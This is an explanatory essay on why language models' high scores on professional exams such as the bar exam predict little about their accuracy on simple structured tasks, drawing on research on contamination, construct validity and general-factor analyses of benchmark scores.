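# Why passing professional exams does not predict how language models do on simple structured tasks

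## High exam scores alongside errors on easy tasks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pass professional exams in law and medicine. In the autumn of 2026, they solved mathematical problems that had been unsolved for more than a century. They also make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. A model may miscount the mugs in a photograph, or follow a simple rule for most of a list and then break it.

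Employers can rely on exams for people because people's abilities tend to be correlated, so they don't check whether a newly qualified lawyer can count. The same inference is much weaker for language models, which matters to anyone deciding whether a model can do a routine job.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. "Jagged Intelligence" (2026), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *The Yale Review*, describes how it is trained. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and computes the probability of each word in its vocabulary coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next word more probable. This cycle repeats over an enormous body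 of web pages, books and transcripts. Further training, much of it using people's judgments of which answer is better, teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To answer a question, the model predicts one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next.

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can be any symbol. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on sliding-tile puzzles with a vocabulary of only 17 tokens: one for each of the fifteen tiles, one for the empty square and one to mark the end of a solution.

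Many recent models write intermediate text before answering, which researchers call test-time reasoning. This lets them do more computation on the problem, much as rough paper helps a person do long division.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. One well-known example, GSM-8K, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A bar exam also becomes a benchmark when someone gives it to several models and marks their answers.

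The easy tasks need a definition too, because "easy" covers a great deal. A simple structured task has explicit rules, a short description and a checkable answer, and most adults can do it without training. Of the three examples below, the first two come from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, a set of elementary questions from Google DeepMind, and the third caught out a leading model in 2024:

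- Count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.
- List the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order, with semicolons between the colours.
- Say which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9.

Some questions are easy without being structured in this sense. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, The Indian Express reported. Most people would notice that the car has to come along, but no stated rule produces the right answer. Such errors resemble errors on simple structured tasks, but they are harder to test for because there is no rule from which to generate many more cases.

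"Most adults" is also vague. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a usable standard for comparison, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who get the same instructions and tools as the AI system.

### How the contrast came to notice

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

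Moravec (1991) traced the history of this pattern in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965, programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. He argued that people see and move superbly and without effort because natural selection has worked on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and people are not especially good at it.

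Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at this kind of labeling until the 2010s.

Popular retellings go further and treat the two difficulties as opposites, so that whatever is hard for people must be easy for machines. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested this claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so the tasks they do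 study will inevitably seem to support the claim. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and points out that computer vision, once a standard example of a skill machines could not acquire, improved abruptly around 2012.

The selection argument seems right, and it does not refute Erdil's weaker version. Another reason not to rely on Moravec here is that he contrasted reasoning, which computers do well, with perception and movement, which they do badly, and some language model errors are on tasks of the first kind. Comparing two decimals is arithmetic, where Moravec in 1991 put ordinary computers a million times ahead of people. A few lines of conventional code can compare decimals or count letters without a mistake. A language model working without such code has to produce the answer as predicted text, so it does not automatically inherit a computer's accuracy on these tasks.

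Exams entered the story in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed 34 results for its new model on tests written for people. The headline was a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers. The rest of the list was less even than the headline suggested. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for admission to graduate study, and only about the 54th on the writing part. It got the top mark, 5, in Advanced Placement biology and a 2 in English literature. On two American mathematics contests it scored 60 out of 150 on the paper for older pupils and 30 out of 150 on the paper for younger ones. (OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentiles for those contests, but the raw scores are plain enough.)

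The phrase that stuck, "jagged intelligence", came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on the social network X on 25 July 2024, he collected examples from the leading models of the day. One model answered incorrectly when asked to compare 9.11 with 9.9. Models made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of kinds of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy wrote that some things worked extremely well while others failed catastrophically, and that it was "not always obvious which is which".

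Ethan Mollick had used the image before Karpathy, in a 2023 study he co-wrote that described a "jagged technological frontier". O'Toole (2026) found, in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick replied to Karpathy within three minutes and pointed to the study. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

Researchers disagree about whether these flaws are fundamental. Karpathy thought they were not. He blamed them mainly on models' lack of knowledge about their own abilities, which he thought better training could supply. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying in late 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that this problem is very fundamental.

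### Where things stand in late 2026

Models have improved quickly on Karpathy's kind of example, and even faster on the hardest problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) recalls that about five years earlier OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on grade-school word problems, when a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the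 next day.

Simple errors have become rarer over the same period but still occur. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 got 96% to 98% of elementary questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when credit required a correct answer on every try and every close variant of a question. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because an original question could enter the set only if at least one of five models got it wrong.

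Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had been giving Claude Fable 5.2 long, expert-level jobs, such as writing games for an undocumented keyboard and planning a business. His impression can be reconciled with the Google DeepMind figures. If a model gets 97% of easy questions right, a person who asks it a few dozen may see one mistake or none, but a company that asks it ten thousand every day will see about three hundred mistakes a day.

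Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026, cited a leading model that read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026). But Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress on elementary questions in the six months to November, so current models may read clocks better than that.

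### Jagged compared with people

Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities compared with the human pattern, with expert-level results beside failures on easy tasks. The comparison with people is part of the definition. Karpathy contrasted models with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he said, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. That is too tidy. As Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out, no single person is equally good at everything. They therefore propose to measure a model against a large group of people, and to count it as jagged only so far as its peaks and dips differ from the group's. A model with the same peaks and dips as people would count as smooth. (They also offer an index that reduces the unevenness to one number.)

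"Easy" here means easy for people. Human abilities would also look uneven if the standard were a pocket calculator, because someone who can run a hospital usually can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Morris and colleagues allow for either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and a model can easily score above the adults but below the experts. This choice makes less difference than usual for simple structured tasks, because ordinary adults get nearly everything right when they pay attention, so even a small, steady error rate shows up as a dip below human performance.

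### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether exam scores predict performance on simple tasks depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a warehouse wants a model to count boxes in photographs, and three candidate models have scored 90, 80 and 70 on a professional exam.

If the buyer only wants to know which model to pick, the exam predicts well when the model that scored 90 also counts boxes best and the model that scored 70 counts them worst. For this purpose, only the models' ranking matters, however high or low their error rates are.

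A manager deciding whether to use any of the three models needs to know how accurate they are, for example whether a model that scores 90 on the exam gets 80% or 99% of the photographs right. The exam could rank the models perfectly even if all three were too inaccurate to use.

The person who has to catch the mistakes also needs to know which photographs the model will get wrong. Even if they knew that the best model would get exactly 97 in a hundred right, they couldn't identify the other three from that figure. If the errors occur only in dim pictures with overlapping boxes, a worker can check just those, but if they can occur in any picture, somebody has to check them all or accept the losses.

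In OpenAI's own report, GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 tests, tied on seven and lost on one, the mathematics contest for younger pupils. The exams therefore mostly agreed on which model was better, although two models from one company provide limited evidence about ranking. But GPT-4's level on one exam was a poor predictor of its level on another. It stood in the 99th percentile for verbal reasoning and below the 5th in Codeforces, a programming competition.

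Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI used smaller models to predict how often it would solve problems at different levels of difficulty in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Performance on a single problem is harder to predict than performance on a group, and OpenAI noted that a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on an individual exercise.

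## What a professional exam score shows about a model

### Why exams work for people

A professional exam covers a small part of what a job requires. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer exercises based on supplied documents. Candidates don't have to count the pages of a contract, or apply a filing rule to the fiftieth document exactly as they applied it to the first. Nearly every adult can do these things, so questions about them would take up time without separating good candidates from bad ones.

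An employer who hires a newly qualified lawyer learns from the exam only that the person knows some law. The employer's confidence about everything else comes from knowing that the candidate is an adult who went through law school. If 99 in 100 adults can copy a date correctly, about 99 in 100 people who pass the bar can too, so the employer learns almost nothing about that skill from the exam. When a language model passes the same exam, the employer has no similar figure for language models.

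*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) similarly notes that doctors take board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies a lot of training that the exam does not measure. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, draws on test theory to argue that designers calibrate and check a test's questions, scoring and interpretation on a defined human population, and that the interpretation can fail outside that population.

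Exams also depend on people being consistent. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that a human exam is unlikely to repeat a question in different words, but small changes in wording are known to affect language models' answers. One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

A model may well have the skills that professional exams leave out, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But researchers need to measure how strong that correlation is in models, because the figures for humans don't apply to them.

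### The GPT-4 bar exam dispute

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of bar exam takers was probably the most widely repeated exam result of 2023. The model scored 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. OpenAI cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The closest he found was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart available online. Illinois had published such charts for its own, similar exam, and on the February 2019 chart a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

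Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois, 68% of candidates passed in July 2022 and 43% passed in February 2023. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart.

July's candidates include some repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 stood among people taking the exam for the first time. Nobody publishes that distribution, so he assumed a bell curve. He set its mean at 287.6, twice the official first-timer average on the multiple-choice half, and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he removed everyone below 270 from the curve. These are the percentiles he reported for GPT-4:

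| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. The lower figure fits his other numbers better. They imply that about 30 in 100 first-timers fail and 62 in 100 score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beats about 32 of the 70 who pass.)

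The essay percentiles are the least certain and may still be too high. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, close to the original 75.7%. But the original researchers had marked the essays themselves by comparing them with sample good answers from Maryland, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners get. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would rank below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers.

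Two of the original researchers, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, rejected the recalculation and called the 90th percentile conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which, according to anecdotal evidence, had harmed law students' learning. They agreed with Martínez that any percentile is hard to calculate because score distributions aren't published.

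Martínez has the stronger argument, since neither of the other side's reasons accounts for the people retaking the exam in the February group. His own figures are rough, though, because they depend on an assumed curve. Both sides accept that GPT-4 passed, and only very large errors in the essay marks would change that.

Martínez's paper also tested how much the prompt affects the score, which matters more to anyone who plans to use a model. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given a carefully written prompt with worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Few human candidates' scores would change that much because of how the questions were introduced.

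None of these percentiles measures how well GPT-4 does simple structured tasks. They rank GPT-4 among people who can nearly all count pages, but they don't show whether GPT-4 can count them.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions may score well by recalling the answers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to OpenAI's exam results in 2023 in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil.

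Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from Codeforces, the programming competition. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The researcher Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Programming skill can't depend on the week a problem came out, so GPT-4 must have been recalling at least part of the solutions.

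OpenAI checked its exams for contamination by searching the training data for three 50-character stretches of each question. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. They thought the bar exam was probably not contaminated, because OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have written a new one. But according to Martínez, the collaborators used official questions that the bar examiners had already released, and he bought the same material from a reseller. Those questions may therefore have been in the training data, though this is less likely for questions that are sold than for questions posted for free.

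More recent evidence comes from Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They studied MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, using six models that included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. They ran three experiments:

- They searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8%, the search results contained both a large part of the question's wording and the correct answer.
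- They had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. In the harder version, a description replaced the name of each key person or thing. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and in law from 63.5% to 43.7%.
- They hid a wrong answer option, or one word of the question, and asked the models to fill it in. On average the models reconstructed enough to flag 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

The web search is the most convincing of the three, although it shows only that a model could have seen a question. The 72.5% is much too high as an estimate of memorisation because Reddy M and Karmakar measured the models' success at filling in a missing word against random guessing from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting words from context, so they should beat random guessing even on questions they have never seen.

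The rewording experiment has problems as well. It used about 17 questions per subject, and GPT-4o did slightly better on the reworded questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the originals, barely above the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests a fault in how the experimenters collected its answers. Their breakdown by subject also implies an average of 66% on the original questions, not 61.5%. And describing a thing instead of naming it may simply make a question harder. The study makes a good case that exposure to test questions is common, but it can't tell anyone how many points of a given score come from it. (It does offer an estimate, about four points overall, but that comes from a formula that multiplies accuracy by the contamination rate and a constant.)

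Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, ran a cleaner test on stronger models. They gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. The exams had 1,171 questions and a pass mark of 65%, and they left out the essay questions. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, passed all 30 exams.

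These sample exams are free online, so the two models might have memorised them. To test this, Ul Haq and Cabot took questions that each model had answered correctly and changed them without changing what they asked. They swapped in synonyms, added irrelevant sentences, reordered the options, added wrong options, or replaced all the options with irrelevant ones plus "none of the above". Of 515 altered questions, GPT-5 got 93.6% right and Gemini 91.5%.

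The baseline is 100% because the test used only questions that the model had already answered correctly. Some of the drop is probably ordinary variation between attempts, and a fair comparison would also retest the models on the unchanged questions. Even at face value, a drop of six to nine points is too small for rote memory of the wording to explain most of the score. Contamination therefore seems to inflate the exam results of strong recent models, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for them.

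Twelve of GPT-5's 33 mistakes were on the "none of the above" questions. A person who knows the right answer will usually notice that it isn't listed, but GPT-5 sometimes picked an irrelevant option.

### Knowledge questions and practical tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that professional exams, especially the bar exam, test too much subject knowledge and too little of the skill that work requires, because skill is harder to test in a standardized way. Knowledge is also what language models are best at. They considered contamination a lesser problem. Martínez adds that people take the bar exam closed-book, whereas a model has absorbed so much text in training that it effectively takes the exam open-book.

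The software-testing board classifies each exam question by what it demands, and about two thirds of the questions ask candidates only to recall a term or understand a concept. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, correctly answered 98% of the recall questions, 89% of the understanding questions, 86% of those that required applying a concept and 81% of those that required analysis. People may well show the same decline. But an exam made up mostly of recall and understanding questions will show a model at its best. Ul Haq and Cabot also did not have any model test a piece of software.

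Results differ on an exam that requires candidates to do the work. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies people's skill with office software. Each task gives the candidate a document and typically 5 to 15 instructions, such as putting a heading in a named font or adding a chart. A program then checks the finished file against a list of criteria, 7,118 across all the tasks, and gives partial credit. Many of the individual instructions are close to simple structured tasks because they are explicit and checkable, though a person needs to know the software to follow them.

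Lv and colleagues first had seven models write one program per task to edit the document, with no chance to run it and fix mistakes. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 36.6% of the points, GPT-5.5 earned 36.2%, and the worst model earned 2.8%. More than a third of Claude's programs crashed. The researchers then tried two coding agents, which are models set up to run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, reached 53.0%, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, reached 68.8%.

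The pass mark for the full examination, which also has multiple-choice questions, is 60 out of 100, so Codex's result would be respectable for a human candidate. Solutions that candidates had shared online averaged 95.5%, but that isn't the average for all candidates, because people don't usually share their failures.

The researchers roughly labelled the other points that Codex lost once the crashes were nearly gone, and 97% were for getting the right kind of object with a wrong property, such as a colour, a style name or an animation setting. A person picks an animation from a gallery in two or three clicks, whereas a model that writes code has to supply the effect's internal name from memory. Part of the gap therefore comes from making the models write code, and a model that operated the software through the screen might do better or worse. The Chinese instructions explain little of the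 gap for the strongest models, because Claude scored 34.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0% with everything translated into English.

Two other results would be surprising in a person. In a single attempt, Claude scored lower on the foundational PowerPoint tasks (21.8%) than on the advanced ones (25.9%). Codex did worse on 23 of the 200 tasks than GPT-5.5 did in a single attempt, sometimes because Codex's later changes damaged work that was already correct.

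These two studies don't establish that models know things but can't do them, because the exams cover different subjects and the best agent did fairly well. Models released since will probably score higher. Still, GPT-5.5 scored 36% on formatting documents, which nobody would have predicted from knowing only that the older GPT-5 had passed all 30 certification exams.

### Construct validity

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM-8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but think the broader claim that it measures logical reasoning needs more support. Similarly, a bar exam could be a fair test of legal knowledge but a poor test of whether a model can sort a client's files.

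Their review suggests that the people who build benchmarks often leave this question open. A team of 29 experts read 445 articles presenting language model benchmarks, drawn from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 38.2% used material from human exams or other existing sources.
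- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and everything since 2024. When two experts read the same article, their agreement was only moderate. But the shortfalls are large enough that a few disputed judgments wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

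Bean and colleagues also give an example of how reusing an exam can hide a model's failure on something easy. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do very well on it and still go wrong on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers. The choice of numbers hardly matters for a person, because anyone who can solve the problem can do the longer arithmetic with a calculator or some patience.

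A test can also measure something different from what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Its questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask, for example, which of two people is strong, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

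A benchmark's scoring method also predicted which other benchmarks it would resemble, about twice as strongly as the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Much of this effect came from benchmarks scored by another language model. An exam result may therefore partly reflect how well a model handles that type of exam.

### What an exam score supports

A high score is good evidence that a model has broad knowledge of a field and can use it to answer exam-style questions. GPT-5 and Gemini kept more than nine in ten of their correct answers when the questions changed, which would be hard to do without knowing the subject. The exam is relevant evidence for a job that consists of answering such questions, like explaining a legal term or suggesting which rule might apply. But the pass mark is no guide to how much error is acceptable in that job, since a candidate can pass a software-testing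 exam with a third of the marks missing.

Exam scores also show real progress between generations of models. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested an earlier GPT model on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. The model easily beat random guessing and reached the average passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts, but overall it scored about 17 percentage points below human candidates. A few months later, GPT-4 outscored them. Martínez's recalculation lowers GPT-4's percentile but still puts it at the 62nd among first-time takers, compared with about the 2nd for GPT-3.5, a gain he calls impressive.

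Small differences in exam scores mean much less than large ones. Of the 30 software-testing exams, two versions of GPT-5 with the same underlying parameters passed 29 and 30, and GPT-5.2, a later release, passed 27. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, passed 18, so someone choosing a model for work that depends on knowing about software testing could reasonably rule it out before paying to try the others.

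## How far scores on one test predict scores on another

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a model's high exam score is some evidence of how it will do on other tests. This tendency is stronger in models than in people, and it is the best argument for trusting exam scores. But it only helps predict how a model ranks against other models, and all of them can still do badly on the same easy task.

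### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence, explained this pattern. Researchers measure this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Two tests correlate at 1 if their scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and at 0 if the scores show no linear trend. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at roughly 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

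Ten tests have 45 correlations between them, and factor analysis is a way of condensing these. The analyst assumes that each model has one hidden number, its general ability, and that each test has a weight, called a loading, for how closely its scores follow that ability:

score on a test = loading × general ability + everything peculiar to that test

A general factor is a single hidden dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Before fitting one, the analyst rescales every test so that the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1. Each test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Two tests that share nothing except this factor should have a correlation equal to the product of their loadings. If no set of loadings comes close to the real correlations, the analyst adds a second factor, then a third if needed.

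Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The highest loading was 0.943, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Multiplying the two gives an expected correlation of about 0.72 between those benchmarks. (The 75% is the average of the ten squared loadings.)

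Earlier studies of much weaker models had found the same pattern. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (March 2024), Ilić and Gignac collected scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models were near-copies of one another, so they cut the sample to 591. They found strong evidence for a general factor, and got very similar results from two larger samples with looser rules for removing copies. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned.

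Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks chosen because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. Several are close to simple structured tasks, such as counting the objects in a list or tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, at 0.64 on average, and the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Scores on easier tasks therefore also tend to rise with scores on other tasks, at least among models that differ enormously in size.

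The most recent study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), covers 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so the main results are based on those. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's sample. Zhu also used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variation.

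The data in these four studies come from only two websites, since Haznitrama and colleagues also used Artificial Analysis. But Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps its own collection of benchmark results, found a similar pattern, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. As a statistical pattern, the general factor is among the best-established findings in language model testing.

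### Model size and release date

Scores on different tests correlate partly because the samples mix models from different years. A large model from 2026 will outscore a small one from 2022 on nearly every test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this raises the correlations, because early models do badly on all the tests and late models do well. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks whose results span several years.

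Kearns removed the effect of model size by predicting each score from the number of parameters, then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as for people. Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of recent models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

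The adjusted figures matter more to a buyer, who usually chooses among models released at about the same time. Krakauer examined such groups using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. From September 2024, when models with test-time reasoning arrived, it accounted for 64%. The later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the change as suggestive.

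### One ability or several

Researchers disagree about how many abilities explain the scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks.

The number of factors depends on which tests go into the analysis and on when the analyst stops adding factors. Maimon and colleagues aimed for factors that explained 85% of the variation. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor from random numbers would, which left one.

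One of Maimon and colleagues' eight factors, "precision and fidelity", is relevant to simple structured tasks. It covers exact agreement with a reference answer, a number or a factual detail. It is separate from their factor for graduate-level reasoning, so a model could be strong on one and weak on the other. This is weak evidence, because their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, and 60 models is a small sample for eight factors.

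Zhu tested whether one overall score is enough for someone choosing a model to predict how it will do on a particular test. He used four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step computer tasks, hiding one at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, but these methods were less accurate overall.

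Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar conclusion from 39 benchmarks. A single dimension fits the scores very well. "Claudiness" is a smaller second dimension, which Epoch AI associates with Anthropic's Claude models. One overall score therefore predicts well how models will compare on another benchmark of this kind, and a few more dimensions improve the prediction a little.

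### The same ranking at a much lower level

Factor analysis does not show how accurate a model is, because it starts by rescaling every test so that the average model scores 0. This removes the information about whether the average model got 95% or 30%.

In an invented example, five models have each taken a professional exam and a set of simple puzzles that ordinary adults get 98% right.

| Model | Exam (% correct) | Puzzles (% correct) |
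|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 24 |
| C | 80 | 31 |
| D | 85 | 35 |
| E | 90 | 40 |

Across the five models, the correlation between exam and puzzle scores is 0.996, so a factor analysis would find an almost perfect general factor. Yet every model scores about 50 points lower on the puzzles than on the exam. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, and it would still be 0.996 if every puzzle score were 50 points higher. A buyer who picks model E for its exam score gets the best puzzle solver of the five, but it fails more than half the puzzles, which is too many for it to be useful.

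An exam score is much more useful for predicting a model's puzzle score once somebody has tested several other models on the puzzles. A straight line through the five points predicts that a sixth model with 84 on the exam would get about 34 on the puzzles. Without any puzzle scores, an exam score of 84 gives no reason to expect 34 rather than 84. Zhu's method likewise learned from other models' scores on a hidden benchmark before predicting how one model would do on that benchmark.

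A company with its own task usually can't find published scores for how models do on its invoices or photographs. It can get scores by running a handful of models on the task.

### Ceilings and missing tests

Scores on two tests also won't reliably correlate if the models are equally good at one of them. Suppose five leading models would each get 97% right in the long run on some easy test, and each answers 200 questions. Luck will typically move each score by about a percentage point, so one model may get 96% and another 98.5%. Their ranking is due to chance, so it will tend not to match their ranking on any other test.

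Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly vary, which makes it useless for factor analysis. A low correlation among today's best models may therefore mean only that their scores are all near the maximum. A high correlation across several years of models comes mostly from the difference between good models and bad ones. Neither correlation is enough to determine which of two leading models makes fewer mistakes on an easy task.

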